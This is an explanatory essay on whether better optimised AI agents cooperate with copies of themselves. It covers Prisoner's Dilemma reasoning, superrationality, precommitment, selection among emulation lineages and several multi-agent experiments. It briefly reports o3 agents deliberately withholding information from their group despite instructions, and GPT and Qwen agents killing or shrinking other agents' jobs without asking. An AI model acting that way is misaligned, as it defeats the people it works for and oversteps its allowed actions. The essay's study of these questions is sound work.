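# Whether more capable, better optimised agents would cooperate more readily with copies of themselves

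## What is meant by a copy, by cooperation and by a better optimised agent

AI agents are computer programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and one program can run many times at once. Suppose that a company starts two runs of the same language model and gives each a different piece of software to repair. Each run has an hour of computing time to spare, which it can use to fix one more bug in its own software or two more in the other's. It can fix more in the other's because it has already worked out the part of the code that the other is stuck on. Neither run can see how the other uses its hour, and both end before either could return a favour or punish a refusal.

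Some writers expect the two runs to help each other, and are more confident of this the better the model is at pursuing its goals. Others expect a better optimised model to keep its own hour and hope to get the other's. These writers don't always mean the same things by "copy", "cooperate" and "better optimised", and some of the disagreement disappears once the terms are defined.

Software agents commonly face copies of themselves, which people rarely do. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) notes that different people may each have a copy of the same agent act for them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds an economic reason: training a leading model is expensive and duplicating it is easy, so developers can spread the cost over millions of running instances. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses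 a setting similar to the one above. Between four and sixteen researchers each give a queue of jobs to an agent, and all the agents share one overnight computing budget that is too small for every job. When the agents were runs of Claude Opus 5 and could message each other, the group achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% for a single run serving all the researchers.

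### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The two runs with their spare hours are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each run cooperates by giving its hour away and defects by keeping it. The table lists the extra bugs fixed in each run's own task, with the row player's number first.

| | Other run cooperates | Other run defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This run cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **This run defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

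If the other run cooperates, the run that picks the row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other run defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is one bug better whatever the other run does, which is what it means for defecting to strictly dominate cooperating. The table is symmetric, so defecting dominates for the other run too. Two runs that both follow this reasoning get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

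Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both runs cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a run that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and here both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2 instead of 1.

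Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). A game is a prisoner's dilemma if defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) has a payoff table in which a cooperator gives the other player some number of units and a defector keeps one unit for itself. If the cooperator gives two units, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the table above. Defection is dominant whatever the exact sizes of the payoffs, but the sizes matter when a player is unsure what the other will do and has to weigh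 probabilities.

The game must be one-shot, meaning that it is played once, with no later round in which to reward or punish. Repetition would change the analysis a good deal. The payoffs must also represent everything the player cares about. A run that cared equally about both pieces of software would be playing a different game, so it matters a great deal whether copies have a shared goal or self-centred ones.

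The dominance argument holds each of the other player's two possible moves fixed while the first player chooses, regardless of who the other player is. That seems harmless against a stranger. But if the other player is an exact replica, built so that it must make the same move, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument, the only possible outcomes are that both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better because it yields 2 rather than 1. The reply is that a player's move does not cause its replica's move, so defecting still yields one more whatever the replica does. Philosophers remain divided, and the rival decision theories support opposite choices.

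### How alike two copies are

A copy of an agent is another agent running the same program or model. An exact copy also has the same inputs and memory, and very few pairs of agents meet that condition. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents built on language models would need the same underlying model, quantization (the rounding of the model's internal numbers to save memory), surrounding software and instructions. Even then they may not behave identically, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and two runs with different random draws can diverge after a sentence.

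The two runs in the opening case fail the test, since each has its own repair job. They are copies in the looser sense: one model, with different prompts and different memories of the evening's work. This is by far the most common situation in practice. Differences in inputs can matter a lot, depending on the task. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had to spread themselves over services with limited room. Each agent received a number with its instructions, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. The full collection of numbers and prompts was the same in both conditions. In two of the models tested, the agents chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, but the groups whose agents shared a number, and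 so were closer to exact copies, wasted more of the available capacity.

Agents that share a design or a family but not a model are a looser case, strictly near-copies rather than copies. Kundu and colleagues mention agents built on the same publicly known framework, and agents whose models learned from overlapping data and so tend to behave alike. Some of the arguments about copies apply to them in weaker form, because two agents can be more or less similar in how they decide. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reduces this similarity to a single number that each player sees before it moves. A shared brand name is poor evidence of such similarity, because two runs of one model with opposed instructions may decide less alike than two models from different companies with the same instructions.

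### Three ways to be better optimised

"Better optimised" can mean more coherent. The forum essay *Agency and Coherence* illustrates this with imaginary replicators that change their surroundings. Some go round in circles, and others take a wasteful route to a state when another would have got them there more reliably. A coherent replicator never "doubles back" in this way, so it reaches the state it is aiming for more often. Coherence concerns how well an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are, so a run that wants only its own bugs fixed and keeps its hour every time is perfectly coherent.

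"Better optimised" can also mean that developers have trained the agent more heavily on a reward. They run it many times, score what it does, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. More training makes the agent better at earning the score under the training conditions. Whether it also makes the agent more likely to cooperate with its copies depends on what was scored and which other agents it trained with. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives a small demonstration with simple learning programs. Pairs that started from random settings, each repeatedly adjusted to do as well as possible against the other, generally ended in mutual defection. Pairs that had first practised cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents reached partial cooperation after the same kind of adjustment.

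The third meaning is general capability, which broad tests of language models are meant to measure. It does not always come with the other two. A chess engine is trained very hard on one reward but can only play chess. A language model that writes excellent code may still drop a plan halfway through or undo its own earlier work.

Whether better optimised agents cooperate more with their copies may therefore depend on which meaning of "better optimised" is used. Greater coherence might favour cooperation between copies whose goals coincide, while harder training on each agent's own score pushes towards defection. Greater capability could lead to either, since an agent that predicts its copy well can use the prediction to cooperate with it or exploit it. Comparing weaker and stronger language models tests the effect of general capability but provides much less evidence about coherence or reward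 training, because the stronger model usually has more of all three.

### Willing to cooperate, or able to

Two copies can fail to cooperate because one of them is unwilling to make the sacrifice it requires, or because they are unable to carry it out together. Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction between conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate even though they share the same goal. The Prisoner's Dilemma tests only willingness, because any agent that understands the payoff table can carry out either of the two moves.

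There are signs that agents are willing to cooperate outside such games. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports cases, documented by the research organisation METR, in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. But *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often lacked the ability to cooperate, even when they had nothing to sacrifice and nothing to gain from each other's confusion. Two runs of one model received the same maze, each with about half the squares hidden, and had to agree on every move. As a control, one run received both half-maps and solved the maze alone. Of the 32 models studied, virtually all did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one exchange between two runs of Grok 3, the first gave positions as row and then column, the second read them as column and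 then row, and the maze's start and finish squares did not reveal the mistake.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried to measure the two failings separately. Ten runs of one model play for twenty rounds. Each has tasks that need pieces of information held by others, sending a piece costs nothing, and the instructions tell everyone to maximise the group's total revenue. The researchers then automated either the requests or the replies. When the requests are automated, any remaining shortfall should come from agents that do not send what others need. When the replies are automated, it should come from agents that ask badly or submit finished work late. The figures are percentages of what perfect play achieves.

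| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 looks able to cooperate but unwilling, and GPT-4.1-mini looks weak in both ability and willingness. Yadav and colleagues also read the agents' private reasoning and found deliberate withholding. The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests truthfully in ordinary play, but its results collapsed when the system began asking on everyone's behalf. The number of requests might have overwhelmed it, rather than it refusing them. Because sending didn't reduce the sender's payoff, this is also a milder test of willingness than a Prisoner's Dilemma, where helping does reduce the helper's payoff.

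The shared-budget experiment shows that a group's total score can be a misleading measure of cooperation. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which is closer to agents waiting for each other to act than to greed. Adding an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others improved the results at every team size. GPT and Qwen agents often killed or shrank other agents' jobs without asking, yet Paliskara and colleagues found that episodes with such interference usually scored higher than those without it. Whether this interference counts as defection or teamwork therefore depends on whether one judges the acts or the score.

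### Where the two sides part

Some argue that better optimised agents will cooperate more readily with their copies, because copies share goals and reason in the same way. Others argue that an agent optimised for its own payoff will exploit its copy, or that similarity helps only under conditions that optimisation does not create. They disagree on five points: whether copies share goals, whether an agent's choice is evidence of what its copy will choose, whether copies can recognise each other, whether the task benefits from similarity, and what training rewards.

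## The case that better optimised agents would cooperate with their copies

The argument that better optimised agents would cooperate with their copies has no standard statement. Writers on decision theory, brain emulation and the economics of AI have each supplied part of it, usually while arguing for something else. Together they give four separate reasons to expect cooperation: copies may want the same outcome; they may reason alike and know it; an agent that foresees being copied may arrange for its copies to cooperate; and competition may favour groups whose copies cooperate. Better optimisation plays a different part in each, so an objection to one may not affect the others.

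### Common aims

Suppose the two runs with spare hours both have the goal that as many bugs as possible get fixed, no matter whose software they are in. The moves and their results are the same as before, but each run now ranks the results by the total number of bugs fixed.

| | Other run cooperates | Other run defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This run cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **This run defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

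Giving the hour away is now one bug better whatever the other run does, so the runs are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither run has to trust the other, predict it or even know that the other is a copy. They also don't have to care equally about both pieces of software. An hour fixes one bug in a run's own software or two in the other's, so a run will give its hour away if it values fixing a bug in the other's software more than half as much as fixing one in its own.

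*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) calls the extreme case perfect cooperation. Sotala starts from the economist Mancur Olson's account of why large groups of self-interested people often fail to get things that would benefit them all. One member's contribution hardly changes the result, and members who contribute nothing enjoy the benefit anyway, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others. Evolution made people self-interested, but a designer could build minds that are not. Copies of such a mind would share one set of goals and gain nothing by shirking, so they would not need to police each other.

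The same idea appears in economics as a claim about the size of firms. The costs of coordinating people grow faster than their number, which limits how large companies can grow. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that a company staffed by AI systems that all try to do what its chief executive wants would avoid nearly all these costs, because most of them come from differences in values. It would not need to monitor its workers or guard against them hiding information, and it would not get stuck in bad Nash equilibria. Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not run an entire economy if output is all that matters. However, the shared goal in this example comes from the executive, so different models serving the same executive would also share it, while copies serving rival executives would not.

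Once copies share the same aims, only a lack of ability can stop them from cooperating, as in the maze experiment by Davidson and colleagues. A more skilled agent should therefore cooperate better with its copies. Sotala also expects copies to have an advantage over people, who often misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words. Copies can still misunderstand each other, as the two runs of Grok 3 that mixed up rows and columns did.

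All of this assumes that the copies share a goal, which copying does not guarantee. If an agent wants "my bugs fixed", each copy will want its own bugs fixed. Getting better at pursuing a self-centred goal like this does not turn it into a shared one. Sotala grants that uploads (software copies of human minds) might cooperate no better than people do now, and that the advantage depends on how easily designers can modify minds.

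### Matching reasoning

Copies with self-centred goals might still cooperate if each knows that the other reasons as it does. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) trace this argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quote a later version by Howard, whose numbers match the two runs. In this version, a player observes that the other is very similar, is in the same situation and knows all this too. The player infers that they will both reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. As with an exact replica, they will then get either 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting, so the player should cooperate.

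Douglas Hofstadter named this way of thinking superrationality and tried it out on twenty friends in 1983. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes asking each friend to send in a single C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. The friends could not consult each other, and Hofstadter asked them to think only of their own winnings.

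Hofstadter's solution starts from the idea that a valid argument must convince every rational person. Everyone who divides 507 by 13 correctly gets 39. If reasoning also settles whether to cooperate, it settles it the same way for all twenty players, so either all cooperate or all defect. Each player would earn $57 if all cooperated and only $19 if all defected, so each should cooperate. The players' choices don't influence one another. Similarly, a pupil who corrects 49 to 39 doesn't change the other pupils' answers, but can now predict them better.

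Hofstadter also checks whether the players would do better by picking their moves at random. If each player cooperates with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises to $3 when *p* is 1. With the payoffs of the two runs, the expected number of bugs is 1 + *p*, so the best common policy in both games is to always cooperate.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Most of the cooperators had not followed Hofstadter's reasoning either. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh came closest to treating the others as copies. Buresh felt inclined to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed the others felt the same, and calculated that defecting against six or seven cooperators would pay about three times as much as joining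 them. Hofstadter objected that the others could make the same calculation. Buresh had used a self-model to predict the other players but then chose as if their moves were fixed.

The experiment tested clever people who knew only that the others were clever too, whereas copies have much more in common. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, simplifies the game so that a cooperator gives $2 to each of the other nineteen players and a defector keeps $5. If all twenty players are exact copies and nothing in their decisions is random, they either all get $38 or all get $5. Small differences, such as one player's letter being printed in another font, should hardly weaken the correlation between their decisions. Larger differences weaken it more, but cooperation can still be worthwhile. If a player expects three more of the others to cooperate when it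 cooperates than when it defects, it expects to receive $6 more from them, which exceeds the $5 it gives up.

Other work supports parts of this argument. Fourny (2017) proves that in symmetric games the superrational choices meet two standards of rationality that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass defined for players who assume that their choices depend on one another. The proof shows that superrationality is consistent, but it assumes the dependence. There is also some evidence from people. Twins cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma more often than strangers do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although nothing suggests that they do so because they reason alike.

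For the argument to work, the players must be alike, and each must also count on the others to reason this way and to count on everyone else to do so. Barasz and colleagues say it is controversial whether knowing that the other player has similar mental abilities is enough. They also quote the economist Ken Binmore, who held that a rational player must be ready for opponents who think differently and should be able to exploit their mistakes. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether a player has any reason to choose an action because it is evidence of what a copy will do.

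Better reasoners might meet these conditions more easily, since they make fewer mistakes and should notice the symmetry sooner. But they may also know too much about what the other players will do. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who predicts players almost perfectly tells one of them that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The player's own choice then provides hardly any further information about what the others will do, and defecting pays $5 more. It would also pay $5 more if the postal worker had said that all nineteen would cooperate. Similarly, an agent that can learn what its copy will do from something other than its own choice, such as a record of past behaviour, may lose its reason to cooperate.

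Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented a game in which cleverness does harm in another way. Twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. If each of the other nineteen has a 10% chance of pushing, there is about a 13.5% chance that they all hold back, so holding back is worth about $135 on average. If each has a 12% chance of pushing, holding back is worth only about $88, so a sensible player pushes. A player who wavers has reason to think the others are wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt and suspects that a group of "amiable slowpokes" might do better than a group of sharp logicians.

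Wolf's game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody gains by pushing when all the others hold back, but it still matters for copies. The doubt doesn't affect exact copies, because they can't waver differently. It can affect two runs with different prompts, and a model that is better at imagining how its copy might go wrong will find more reasons to protect itself.

### Foresight

A causal decision theorist who rejects matching reasoning can still have a reason to want its copies to cooperate, if it considers the matter before it is copied. Oesterheld imagines a being called Omega telling an agent that it will be copied tonight, and that it and its nineteen copies will play the donation game tomorrow for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega also leaves the agent a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. The agent cares only about its own winnings. If it does nothing,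 all twenty will defect tomorrow and get $5,000 each. If it hypnotises itself into cooperating, the copies will inherit the commitment and all twenty will get $38,000 each.

Causal decision theory recommends the hypnosis. Tonight's decision affects what every copy does tomorrow, because Omega makes the copies from the agent that has read the book. By tomorrow, no player's choice will affect the others, and defecting will be better whatever they do. The agent therefore has to bind itself before the copying. The same is true of an agent that expects to become two runs with a spare hour each. It can expect one extra bug fixed if it leaves the runs free and two if it binds them both to cooperate.

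An agent that does not know which copy it will be can gain from a commitment even when the copies are in unequal positions. Suppose that only one of the two runs will have a spare hour, and that the agent is equally likely to become either. If the run with the hour keeps it, that run gains one bug, so the agent's expected gain is 0.5 bugs. If it gives the hour away, the other run gains two bugs, so the expected gain is 1. Before the copying, the agent should therefore choose the rule that the hour goes to the other run. The rule must be binding, because the run that has the hour would afterwards rather keep it. The agent would prefer this rule only if its chance of being the run with the hour were below two thirds. At 80%, for example, it would expect 0.8 bugs from keeping the hour and only 0.4 from giving it away.

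Instead of adopting a rule, the agent could change its goal so that it values each future run's bugs in proportion to its chance of becoming that run. With equal chances, the run that has the hour would count one bug at home as 0.5 and two bugs elsewhere as 1, so it would give the hour away without any rule. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes a similar point about an individual that cares only about its own future selves. If it is about to become two people and cares equally about both, it will usually get more of what it wants if the two also care equally about each other, so it has a selfish reason to give them that concern before they exist.

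An agent that expects many such situations need not prepare for each one separately. Oesterheld describes a general rule it could adopt instead: from now on, do whatever its present self would have committed to doing. Better optimisation would help here, because the agent has to foresee the copying, work out how its copies will behave, and have enough control over its own future decisions to change them.

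The reasoning only covers copies that the change can affect. A causal reasoner that rewrites itself tonight changes the copies that Omega then makes from it, but not a copy made last week, so it has no reason to be generous to that earlier copy. If two existing copies each rewrite themselves and then multiply, each will produce a family whose members cooperate with each other and defect against the other family. Oesterheld makes the general point that the commitment doesn't extend to copies that do not come from a future version of the agent.

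This excludes the most common way of copying a language model. The company in the opening case starts both runs from a finished model, and neither run existed early enough to bind the other. The developer could have trained the model to cooperate with its copies, but that would be the developer's foresight, not the agent's. The argument applies better to an agent that splits halfway through a job and passes its notes to both successors. It can tell them in the notes to help each other, although they may not obey.

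### Selection

Cooperation could also spread without any agent choosing it for a reason, if groups of copies that cooperate grow faster than groups that don't. Shulman makes this argument about whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate particular human brains closely enough to do the same work. Shulman predicts the rise of superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

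Most of a superorganism's advantage comes from its members' willingness to be deleted. People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. A superorganism could save one of its members at its best moment, start a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also try different training on thousands of copies, keep the most successful and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this.

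In a competitive market, lineages with this advantage would multiply. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another copy, so copying continues until wages only just pay for the hardware. At that point a slightly more productive lineage can outbid the others for computers, and the others can no longer afford to run. Shulman expects countries to face the same pressure. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population, self-concerned citizens would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from brain emulations to intelligent programs in general.

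The payoffs of the two runs illustrate how selection between lineages of copies could favour cooperation, and how selection within a lineage could undermine it. Suppose that a lineage grows each round by a percentage equal to its members' score. A lineage of cooperators grows by 2% and a lineage of defectors by 1%, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors doubles about every seventy rounds. But a copy that begins to defect against its cooperating relatives scores 3, so its descendants grow by 3% a round and gain on the rest of the lineage almost as fast as the lineage gains on its rivals. Shulman's superorganisms avoid this problem by deleting each copy after a short time and starting again from the same saved state, so that altered values have no time to spread.

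The economist Robin Hanson agrees about the direction of the effect but expects it to be much smaller. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of brain emulations, calls all the copies of one person a "clan" and predicts that emulations will trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even identical twins. Clans would borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate over work as units. They would also favour their own members at everyone else's expense. Hanson thinks this nepotism would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today and that emulations would need strong policies against it.

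Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a large one. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and detecting and removing the differences could be expensive. Constantly replacing copies from one saved state avoids this but discards what each copy has learned about its job. Property rights and contracts already provide many of the gains that Shulman describes, and an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before being copied. Hanson concedes that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate "a bit better" because they share the same values.

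The selection argument assumes that lineages compete for a long time, that cooperation passes from one copy to the next, and that something removes defectors within the group. It also concerns which agents become common, so a population can grow more cooperative without any agent in it becoming more coherent or capable. Most of Shulman's gains come from accepting deletion, so they are weak evidence of how much an agent would gain by giving up a spare hour.

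### Mutual defection as a visible mistake

A more general claim about optimisation often underlies all four routes. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, starts with an agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. The agent will pay $50 for a taxi on each leg of the circle and end up where it began, $150 poorer. Anyone, including the agent and its programmers, can see that it would have done better to stay at home.

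The Arbital entry argues that strong and general optimisation should remove behaviour of this kind. Even if nobody objects to the behaviour as irrational, it is enough that someone notices the lost $150, or that a training process rewards agents that keep the money. The entry concludes only that an advanced agent should be able to find and eliminate a specific, harmful mistake that people can predict in advance, because perfect coherence would take too much computation. An incoherence may survive if it doesn't harm the agent, or if a particular kind of optimisation reliably overlooks it.

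The example has only one agent, but supporters extend it to copies by comparing programs instead of moves. A program that defects against its copies earns 1 everywhere it runs, and a program that cooperates with them earns 2. Every instance prefers the second result, as a four-cell table is enough to show. The forum essay *Self-modification as a game theory problem* therefore classes most situations that involve identical copies as "single player" problems, like deciding whether to eat chocolate. On this view, two copies that both defect are like the taxi passenger, a single decision-maker that ends up with less than it could easily have had.

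The analogy is imperfect because the taxi passenger's preferences contradict each other, whereas a run can defect with consistent preferences. Supporters must also argue that a run is mistaken to treat its copy's move as fixed, which depends on the two reasoning alike.

A closer parallel is a causal reasoner that expects to be copied. It would accept a loss to bind its copies to cooperate, since this raises its expected result from 1 bug to 2. After the copying, each copy would accept a further loss to get free, because a free copy gains one bug whatever the other does. If each change takes a tenth of a bug from each copy's result, both copies end up defecting with 0.8 each, instead of the 1 they would have had without either change. Making a commitment and then undoing it at a loss is much like taking taxis in a circle. Strong optimisation should eliminate this pattern, either by making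 the commitment irrevocable or by changing how the agent decides.

It is less clear that optimisation would eliminate ordinary mutual defection. If a developer scores both runs together, the two missing bugs lower the score, and training can correct the behaviour that lost them. If the developer scores each run on its own software and treats the other run's behaviour as part of the environment, defecting always scores one more than cooperating. Training then strengthens the behaviour that supporters of the argument call a mistake. Critics reply that neither run made a mistake, even though the pair did worse.

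## The case that better optimisation is not enough, or works against cooperation

Critics point out that each run in the opening case picks only a row of the payoff table. The other run picks the column, so neither can pick the cell in which both cooperate. Some critics conclude that an agent that gets better at pursuing a self-centred goal will defect against its copy more reliably. Others, including Conitzer and Oesterheld, think that capable agents can cooperate if someone designs the setting for it, but that capability alone cannot replace the design.

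### Two coherent runs, one wasteful pair

According to coherence arguments, advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The arguments add that, to be safe from such strategies, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility (the average value of the results, weighted by their probabilities). The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes this second step. An agent can leave some pairs of options unranked and still avoid dominated strategies, if it never picks anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

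Even if the arguments are sound, they don't support cooperation here. For a run whose only goal is to get its own bugs fixed, giving the hour away is a dominated strategy, so removing its dominated strategies stops it from cooperating.

Supporters therefore apply the argument to the pair. The philosopher David Christensen found a problem with this in 1991, as Easwaran and Stern recount in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. In his example, he thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookie stakes $1 against his $3 that it will rain, and $2 against her $2 that it won't. Each bet looks fair to the person who takes it, yet the couple loses $1 whether or not it rains. Christensen saw nothing irrational in the couple's disagreement, so a sure loss for a group can't show that its members have made a mistake.

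Darrell Rowbottom replied that a couple with a joint bank account would be foolish to go on betting like this when they could simply talk. Easwaran and Stern mostly agree. They think a group is under pressure to be coherent when its members share a value and can coordinate. For example, two congressmen who both want their party to do well should not take actions that cancel each other out. But a congressman and a donor can act this way without being irrational if the law bars them from coordinating, and so can members of opposing parties.

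The two runs meet neither condition, because each one's goal concerns only its own software and they can't communicate. If they shared a goal, they would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no argument about groups would be needed.

Some philosophers deny that a bad joint result counts against the reasoning that led to it. Derek Parfit called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims are worse achieved. Self-interest is such a theory in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Fullhart (2023) argues in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory* that this is no reason to reject it. One person can face the same problem at different ages. A left-wing twenty-year-old, who will be right-wing by sixty, can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes. At sixty he can send another $50,000 to right-wing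 causes. At each age he prefers to fund his own side whatever he does at the other age, but at both ages he would rather make neither donation than make both and have them cancel out.

More intelligence would not help the agents in Fullhart's argument, which already assumes that they know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly about them. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity*, likewise stresses that people can have all the relevant information, follow self-interest correctly and still end up worse off by the standard of self-interest. The essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses this as "If only you'd both been less wise!"

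Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails a test of coherence for groups. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) describes an observer who bets against all the players at once. By choosing a move, a player shows that it would accept that move's payoffs in exchange for those of any other move open to it. A run that cooperates has in effect agreed to swap the payoffs of defecting for those of cooperating, and it loses one bug by the swap whatever the other run does. An observer who holds both runs to such swaps gains two bugs if both cooperate, one if only one does, and nothing if both defect. The paper calls an outcome jointly coherent if it gives the observer no risk-free profit of this kind, so mutual defection is the only jointly coherent outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

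Nau (2006), in *Coherent Cooperation*, explains why this result is weaker support for the critics than it seems. The bets show how a player ranks its own moves, but not how much it would gain if the other player moved differently. Suppose that mutual cooperation gave the runs 0 each, mutual defection gave them 2 each, and any other combination gave them 1 each. The bets would be the same, although mutual defection would now be the best outcome for both. The test therefore can't distinguish this harmless game from a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nau attributes the bad result more to a failure to communicate than to a failure to cooperate.

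The supporters' best reply is that all these arguments hold the copy's move fixed while a run compares its own options. Frahm (2015) drops the assumption that players choose independently and finds that cooperation can then be rational. If two runs are bound to choose alike, defecting is an ordinary mistake. The objection therefore depends on the premise that a run may treat its copy's move as settled whatever it does itself, and making agents more coherent does not determine whether that premise is true.

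### Ten rounds against a copy

According to *Agency and Coherence*, a population of coherent agents will exploit any incoherent ones. A copy is as coherent as the original, so neither can exploit the other in this way. But if their goal is self-centred, each still has a reason to defect, because a defector gains an extra bug in the payoff table. Repeating the game should help, because a run that defects early can expect its copy to retaliate, but it doesn't help if both know when the game will end.

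Suppose that the two runs meet for exactly ten rounds, see each other's moves after every round, and add up their scores. An agent that uses backward induction predicts what it would do later and takes that into account now. In round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so defecting is better, as in a one-shot game. Both runs can work this out during round nine. Cooperating then can't earn cooperation in round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each run ends with 10 points, although ten rounds of cooperation would have given each 20.

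At every step, a run gains only a little by defecting one round sooner. The table shows the result if both runs plan to cooperate up to a certain round and defect from then on, and what one of them would score if it alone stopped cooperating a round sooner.

| Last round of cooperation | Score if both follow the plan | Score for a run that stops one round sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 21 |
| 9 | 19 | 20 |
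| 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 |
| None | 10 | – |

In this game, two copies do worse when they are better at reasoning about each other. A run would gain a point by thinking one step ahead of its copy, but the copy reasons equally well and takes the same step, so each loses a point. Two runs that can follow this reasoning for only three steps end with 17 points each, while two that can follow it to the end get 10 each.

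Backward induction depends heavily on the runs knowing how many rounds there are. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the game still lasts ten rounds on average, but no round is known to be the last. Suppose the copy plays what Conitzer and Oesterheld describe as a grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting ever after. Cooperating throughout is then worth 20 points on average. Defecting at once is worth an average of 12, with 3 points from the first round and 1 from each of the nine expected to follow. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is above one half. Backward induction is therefore a strong argument about tasks with a fixed end, such as a job with a deadline, and a weak one about open-ended dealings.

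Supporters can also answer it for games of known length. The last column of the table describes a run that stops cooperating before its copy does, which can't happen when the two are exact copies with the same history. A run that compares only the scores in the middle column should cooperate for all ten rounds. A causal decision theorist rejects this comparison for the same reason as in the one-shot game, and the argument about the earlier rounds can't start until that dispute is settled for round ten.

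### Cooperation by design

Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that intelligent agents can each serve their own principal (the person or group they act for) faithfully and still produce a result that every principal regrets. They treat it as an open question in decision theory whether rational agents must defect against their copies.

In one of their examples, two charitable funds have $10,000 each to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and a dollar spent on the other town's streets at 0. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, because each benefits from the other's donation. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other fights warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. The funds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they would still be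 in one if copies of one excellent model ran them, as long as each copy had its own fund's goals.

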